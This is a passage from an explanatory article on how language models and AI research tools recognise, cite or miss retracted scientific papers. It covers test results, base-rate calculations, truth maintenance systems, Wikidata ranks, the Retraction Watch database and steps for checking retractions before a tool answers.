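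The models had learned something about retractions, because they tended to identify the same retracted papers. All three identified 14 of the retractions, whereas fewer than one would be expected if their answers were unrelated. But their explanations were usually wrong. For example, Gemma correctly identified a retracted paper on superconductivity but gave data fabrication as a reason, which the official notice did not.

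When a model answered that a paper had not been retracted, it often explained that the title and abstract did not mention a retraction. These answers were apparently based on the text in the context instead of on recall, so a different prompt might have brought out more knowledge.

Thelwall also tested the models on 34,070 papers that had not been retracted. Given the title and abstract, the models made 28 false claims of retraction and gave 48,803 correct answers, a false alarm rate of about 0.06%. With the full text, the rate was 0.11%, and nearly half the responses contained no usable answer.

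Such a low rate suggests that a model's claim of retraction is trustworthy, but that also depends on how rare retractions are. Let r be the share of papers that journals have retracted, s the share of those that the model recognises, and f the false alarm rate. By Bayes' rule, the probability that a claim of retraction is right is

s × r / [s × r + f × (1 − r)]

Estimates of r vary. In *Do links to retracted papers predict future retractions?*, Mohasel Arjomandi (2026) followed 10.5 million biomedical papers published from 2015 to 2023 and found that journals later retracted 4,323 of them (0.041%). *Prevalence and Trends in Global Retractions Explored Through a Topic Lens* (2025) cites estimates of 2 to 8 retractions per 10,000 papers and an annual rate above 0.2% in 2022. The table takes s = 15.1% from the combined results of Thelwall's three models, which recognised 73 of 483 retractions,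 and f = 0.057% from the false alarm rate for titles and abstracts.

| Share of papers retracted | Correct claims of retraction per million papers | False claims per million papers | Share of claims that are right |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.04% | 60 | 573 | 10% |
| 0.2% | 302 | 572 | 35% |
| 1% | 1,511 | 568 | 73% |
| 10% | 15,114 | 516 | 97% |

If a user asks about ordinary papers, nine in ten of the model's claims of retraction will be wrong. At a retraction rate of 0.04%, 400 papers in a million have been retracted, and the model identifies only 60 of them. An answer that a paper has not been retracted is therefore almost uninformative, because it lowers the chance that the paper has been retracted only from 0.040% to 0.034%.

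These figures combine rates from two different kinds of paper. The 161 retracted papers were famous, so models would probably recognise fewer ordinary retractions, and the true figures in the last column would be lower. False alarms may also be much more common for some authors.

In 2025, Konradin Metze and colleagues asked 21 chatbots which of 132 papers had been retracted, according to Retraction Watch's *AI unreliable in identifying retracted research papers, says study*. The list contained 50 retracted papers by Joachim Boldt, a German researcher with a record number of retractions, 50 of his unretracted papers, and 32 by other people named J. Boldt. On average, the chatbots identified fewer than half of the retracted papers. They wrongly labeled as retracted almost 18% of Boldt's other papers and about 4.5% of those by his namesakes.

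Half of the 100 papers by Boldt were retracted. On average, the chatbots therefore made fewer than 25 correct claims and about 9 false ones, so at most about 74% of their claims were right. With the rates from Thelwall's models, the figure for such a list would be above 99%. The wording of the question may explain part of this difference, because asking which papers on a list have been retracted implies that some have. The higher false alarm rate for Boldt's papers suggests that the chatbots also relied on his reputation.

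The researchers repeated the test on seven of the chatbots three months later and got different answers. Some chatbots now described papers as "worth double-checking", which is of little use to someone relying on the chatbot to check them.

### Chatbots and research tools that search

A system with web search can look up a retraction notice instead of relying on what it learned in training. In *Performance of AI Tools in Citing Retracted Literature*, Labenbacher, Niederer and colleagues tested nine free tools between June and September 2025. They used the ten most cited retracted papers, including the 1998 *Lancet* paper on the MMR vaccine, and five recently retracted ones. For each paper, they requested an overview of the topic, a list of relevant articles and a summary of the paper, and asked whether it had been retracted and why. The last three tools in the table are marketed specifically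 for research.

| Tool | Papers with all five answers right (of 15) | Papers that appeared in overviews without a warning (of 15) |
|---|---|---|
| ChatGPT 5 | 8 | 3 |
| Claude | 7 | 6 |
| ChatGPT 4 | 6 | 3 |
| Gemini | 6 | 3 |
| Perplexity | 5 | 6 |
| Microsoft Copilot | 4 | 2 |
| SciSpace | 0 | 8 |
| ScienceOS | 0 | 6 |
| Consensus | 0 | 6 |

The scoring was strict in that calling a retracted paper "heavily criticized" counted as an error, but lenient in that a tool passed the overview questions if it failed to find the paper. Labenbacher and colleagues suggest that the research tools did badly because they rely on databases that are not updated often enough, but they did not test this.

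There is some evidence that better retraction data helps AI research tools refer to fewer retracted papers. In June 2025, MIT Technology Review tested four tools with questions based on 21 retracted papers, according to the copy of its report in the AI Incident Database. Elicit referred to 5 of the papers, Perplexity to 11, Ai2 ScholarQA to 17 and Consensus to 18, all without mentioning a retraction. Consensus then added retraction data from several sources, including Retraction Watch, and referred to only 5 in a later test.

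Chatbots also sometimes use retracted papers without mentioning the retraction. In *AI misuse of retracted literature*, Yao, Gu and colleagues (2025) gave three chatbots the conclusions of 93 retracted papers on stem cells and asked which study had reached each one. ChatGPT-4o used retracted papers in 74 answers and pointed out the retraction in 46. Grok 3 used them in 69 and pointed it out in 32. DeepSeek used a retracted paper in only one answer, but it invented references in 82 of the 93.

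How much people have written about a retraction can also affect whether an AI tool mentions it. Tay's *How should academic retrieval augmented generation (RAG) systems handle retracted works?* compares a widely discussed retraction with one that had attracted almost no comment. Ai2 ScholarQA described the criticism and retraction of the widely discussed paper but summarised the obscure one without a warning. OpenAI's and Gemini's Deep Research tools, which search the general web, flagged both. Two papers are too few to rank the tools.

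Most of these tests used models from 2024 and 2025, and more recent evidence is anecdotal. In *When Truth Pays the Disinformation Tax* (October 2026), McIntosh and Agrawal reported two cases in which they asked ChatGPT for trustworthy research and it recommended a retracted paper. One was a study of soy labels and taste that the journal had retracted in 2017. The other, on the immune system, had been retracted in 2024 for falsified data, and ChatGPT called it the "one authoritative citation" to use. These cases show that the problem persists but not how common it is.

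### Storing the reasons for a belief

Computer scientists had a method for withdrawing a program's beliefs decades before language models. In 1979, Jon Doyle described a truth maintenance system, a program that records the reasons for each of its beliefs. The program labels a belief "in" if at least one of its reasons holds, and "out" otherwise. A reason can require some beliefs to be in and others to be out.

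Take three beliefs about an invented drug:

- A: The journal has retracted the drug trial.
- B: The drug lowers blood pressure.
- C: The hospital should offer the drug.

Nothing supports A at first. The trial supports B only while A is out, and B supports C. The table shows what happens when new information arrives.

| Event | A | B | C |
|---|---|---|---|
| The journal publishes the trial | out | in | in |
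| The journal retracts it | in | out | out |
| An independent trial finds the same effect | in | in | in |

The retraction gives A a reason, which removes the only reason for B and therefore for C. The independent trial then gives B a second reason that does not depend on A. If this trial had been in the system from the start, B and C would have stayed in. If the journal instead reversed its retraction, A would go out and the original reason for B would hold again, so nobody would need to re-enter B or C.

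When B is "out", the program suspends judgement on it rather than treating it as false. To reject B after the retraction, the program would need a separate belief that the drug has no effect, with its own reasons. Editing methods for language models often lose this distinction between suspending judgement and disbelief.

The program also avoids both of the errors that models made when users withdrew a statement, which were keeping a conclusion that had lost all its support and dropping one that still had some. But someone has to record every reason correctly. If the hospital had another good reason to offer the drug and nobody entered it, the program would withdraw a sound recommendation. The program also treats each reason as either holding or not, so it cannot represent a retraction that only weakens the evidence.

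A language model's weights contain no comparable list of reasons. Software could keep such a list outside the model and include only currently supported beliefs in the model's context. This would be practical for a small set of important claims, such as those behind a medical guideline, but probably not for everything a model learns from a large corpus.

### Marking a claim as false

Wikidata, the public database behind many of Wikipedia's fact boxes, lets editors keep a wrong statement and give it a "deprecated" rank, because if they deleted it, another editor might find the same error in an old source and add it again. Editors can attach the source and a reason for the rank, such as a misprint, and enter the correct value next to it.

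Editors are supposed to use this rank for statements that were never true. A statement that used to be true, such as the United Kingdom's membership of the European Union, keeps its normal rank and gets an end date. This separates refuted claims from outdated ones.

The benefit depends on how software reads the database. Wikidata's simplest queries leave out deprecated statements. This protects users from the error, but a chatbot that relies on such queries cannot tell whether editors have rejected a claim or never considered it. To say that a claim is false and explain why, the chatbot has to request the deprecated statements and the reasons editors deprecated them.

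Most databases record only what is true. There are far too many false statements to list, so a database of negative statements has to be selective. Wikidata lets editors enter "no value", for example to record that Elizabeth I of England had no husband. This differs from "unknown value", which means a value exists but nobody knows it. In 2020, Hiba Arnaout, Simon Razniewski and Gerhard Weikum proposed finding useful negative statements by comparing similar people. Many leading physicists have won a Nobel Prize, so it is informative to record that Stephen Hawking did not.

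This method has to infer the negative statement from a missing entry, which is risky. The inference relies on a rule that the computer scientist Raymond Reiter named the closed-world assumption in 1978, which treats a statement as false if it does not follow from the database. The rule works for an airline's own timetable. If the timetable lists no noon flight from Oslo to Rome, the airline does not have one. Under the open-world assumption, a missing statement is treated as unknown.

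The closed-world assumption gives right answers only if the database is complete for the question. A list of drug interactions may omit a pair of drugs because researchers found them safe together, or because nobody has tested the combination. A chatbot that reads the omission as "no interaction" could cause serious harm. Completeness can also vary within one database, which might list every member of the European Union but only a few children of medieval nobles.

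### What a retraction database covers

Crossref, the organisation that registers digital object identifiers (DOIs) for most journals, acquired the Retraction Watch database in 2023 and made it public. According to Crossref's *Retraction Watch*, staff update it every working day. Each entry gives the paper's title, authors and journal, the dates of the paper and the notice, their DOIs where available, and reasons chosen from a fixed list. It also records whether the notice is a retraction, a correction, an expression of concern (a journal's warning that a paper may be unreliable) or a reinstatement. The database covers corrections and expressions of concern less thoroughly than retractions.

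Software can download the whole database or query Crossref online. In a query result, the record of a retraction notice gives the DOI of the affected paper, the date, the type of change, and whether the information came from the publisher or Retraction Watch. Crossref warns that the same retraction may appear more than once, so a program that counts retractions has to remove duplicates.

When Crossref acquired Retraction Watch's data, publishers had registered about 14,000 retractions with Crossref, while Retraction Watch had about 43,000, according to Information Today's *Crossref acquired Retraction Watch data to open it for the scientific community*. Together they covered around 50,000. A program that used only the publishers' records would therefore have missed about 72% of the known retractions, compared with about 14% for one that used only Retraction Watch.

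Even an incomplete database catches far more retractions than a model's memory. Suppose again that journals have retracted 400 of a million papers. Thelwall's models would clear about 340 of the retracted papers, while a database search that misses 14% of retractions would clear about 56. It is therefore fairly safe to treat a paper that is missing from the database as not retracted.

It is not safe to treat a paper's claims as true because the paper is absent from the database. The database records actions by journals, and many false claims appear in papers that no journal has retracted, or have never appeared in a paper. An entry in the database also does not establish that a claim is false, since journals retract papers for other reasons. Among the retracted papers that Gracia matched in peS2o, 11% of the notices cited plagiarism and 10% cited duplicate publication.

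### Checking a paper before the model answers

Suppose a user asks a research tool whether green coffee extract reduces obesity, and its search returns a retracted trial. To handle this correctly, the tool has to identify the paper, check whether it has been retracted, pass the retraction notice to the model and make sure the answer takes the notice into account.

Software can easily identify a paper if the search result includes its DOI. An uploaded PDF, a preprint or a quotation on a news site may have no DOI, or a different one from the published version. The software then has to match titles, which is less reliable. Thelwall and colleagues found that databases recorded the same title differently when it contained Greek letters, hyphens or subscripts, and that some journals publish the retraction notice as a separate document with its own DOI. Gracia checked 150 matches made by title and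 year and found that 5 were wrong.

The software then looks the paper up. This fails if the database lacks the retraction or if the software uses an old copy of it. The most common failure may be that developers do not include the check, although the data is free. If the paper is listed, the software should retrieve the reason and date as well as the status, because a user needs to know whether the journal retracted it for faked data or for a missing ethics approval.

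A tool can have a record of a retraction but fail to pass it to the model that writes the answer. Tay found that the databases behind two tools, scite and Primo, marked a paper as retracted, but their assistants summarised it without a warning. Undermind warned about one paper whose title in its records included the word "RETRACTED", but not about another retracted paper whose recorded title lacked the word. ChatGPT, Gemini and NotebookLM also summarised an uploaded PDF with a large "RETRACTED" stamp across the page without mentioning the retraction unless the user asked.

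A clear label in the context can make models much more likely to choose a corrected text over the erroneous original. Gracia showed five models two versions of passages from European Union laws, one with an error and one with the official correction. In one law, for example, the error set the minimum time for keeping certain records at one year instead of two. Without labels, the models chose the corrected version 53% of the time, which is close to chance, and the four larger models mostly chose whichever version came second. When each version had a date and a label identifying it as the original text or the correction, those four models chose correctly 99 to 100% of the time, while the smallest, Mistral 7B, did so 65% of the time.

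This test was easy because the model was asked which version applied, and the label almost gave the answer. A user asking about green coffee would not mention retractions. Still, the result suggests that larger models can use a text's status if the software puts a clear label next to the text.

Some tools avoid the problem by removing retracted papers from the search results. Tay found that Scopus AI did this, and recommends it as the default. Removing a paper prevents the model from citing it, but also removes the retraction notice. If the model learned the paper's claim in training, it may repeat the claim from memory with nothing in the context to contradict it. Tay also recommends an optional mode that keeps retracted papers, marks them clearly and gives the model the notices.

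The last step is to check the answer. A simple program can search it for citations of retracted papers and add a warning to any that lack one. Tay recommends doing this without a language model, so that the warning appears even if the model misses the retraction. But the program cannot check whether the reasoning is sound. It would pass an answer that mentions the retraction and still recommends green coffee because of the trial, or one that concludes from the retraction that green coffee has no effect.

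Benchmarks could encourage developers to add these steps. *Dead Science Walking* (2026) proposes a score that penalises AI research systems for using retracted work as support without a warning, but not for discussing a retraction as history. Because retractions are rare, a system that ignored them would still score well on ordinary questions, so the test is informative mainly on subjects where retractions are common.

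The tool handles a retracted paper correctly only if all four steps work. If each step works 95% of the time, independently of the others, the tool handles 0.95⁴, or about 81%, of retracted papers correctly.

### Claims that survive in later papers

Even when every step of the check works, it can miss a retracted claim, because the search may return a later paper that repeats the claim. That paper has its own DOI, which is not in the database. The *Cureus* article that described bixonimania as a real condition was one such paper until the journal withdrew it in 2026.

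Researchers often cite papers after journals have retracted them. Gracia randomly sampled 400 papers retracted at least two years earlier and found 397 in OpenAlex, a public catalogue of research. Of these, 53% had at least one citation from a work published a year or more after the retraction. OpenAlex correctly marked 392 of the 397 as retracted, so these citations continued even though the information was easy to find. Gracia confirmed and read only 24 of the citations. None mentioned the retraction, and 15 relied on the paper's results, but the sample is too small to give a reliable rate.

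Few papers that cite retracted work are later retracted themselves. In Mohasel Arjomandi's study of 10.5 million papers, 2.1%, or about 220,000, cited a paper that a journal had already retracted. Journals later retracted 0.27% of the papers with one such reference, almost eight times the rate for papers with none (0.035%).

A tool could warn about every paper that cites retracted work, but most of those warnings might be pointless, because a paper may cite a retracted study as background or to criticise it. In a truth maintenance system, a citation would count as a reason only if the conclusion depended on it, and a list of references does not show which citations the conclusion depends on.

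Someone has to read the paper to find out whether its conclusions depend on the retracted source, which is practical where the stakes are high. Cochrane, which publishes systematic reviews of medical research, uses the Retraction Watch data to flag retracted studies in its database of clinical trials. According to Retraction Watch's *Just over 400 U.S. patents contain citations to retracted scientific papers*, Cochrane now also identifies the reviews that rely on those studies. A systematic review lists the trials it combines, so an editor can remove the retracted one, recalculate the result and see whether the conclusion still holds. For most other papers, nobody has recorded which conclusions depend on which sources.
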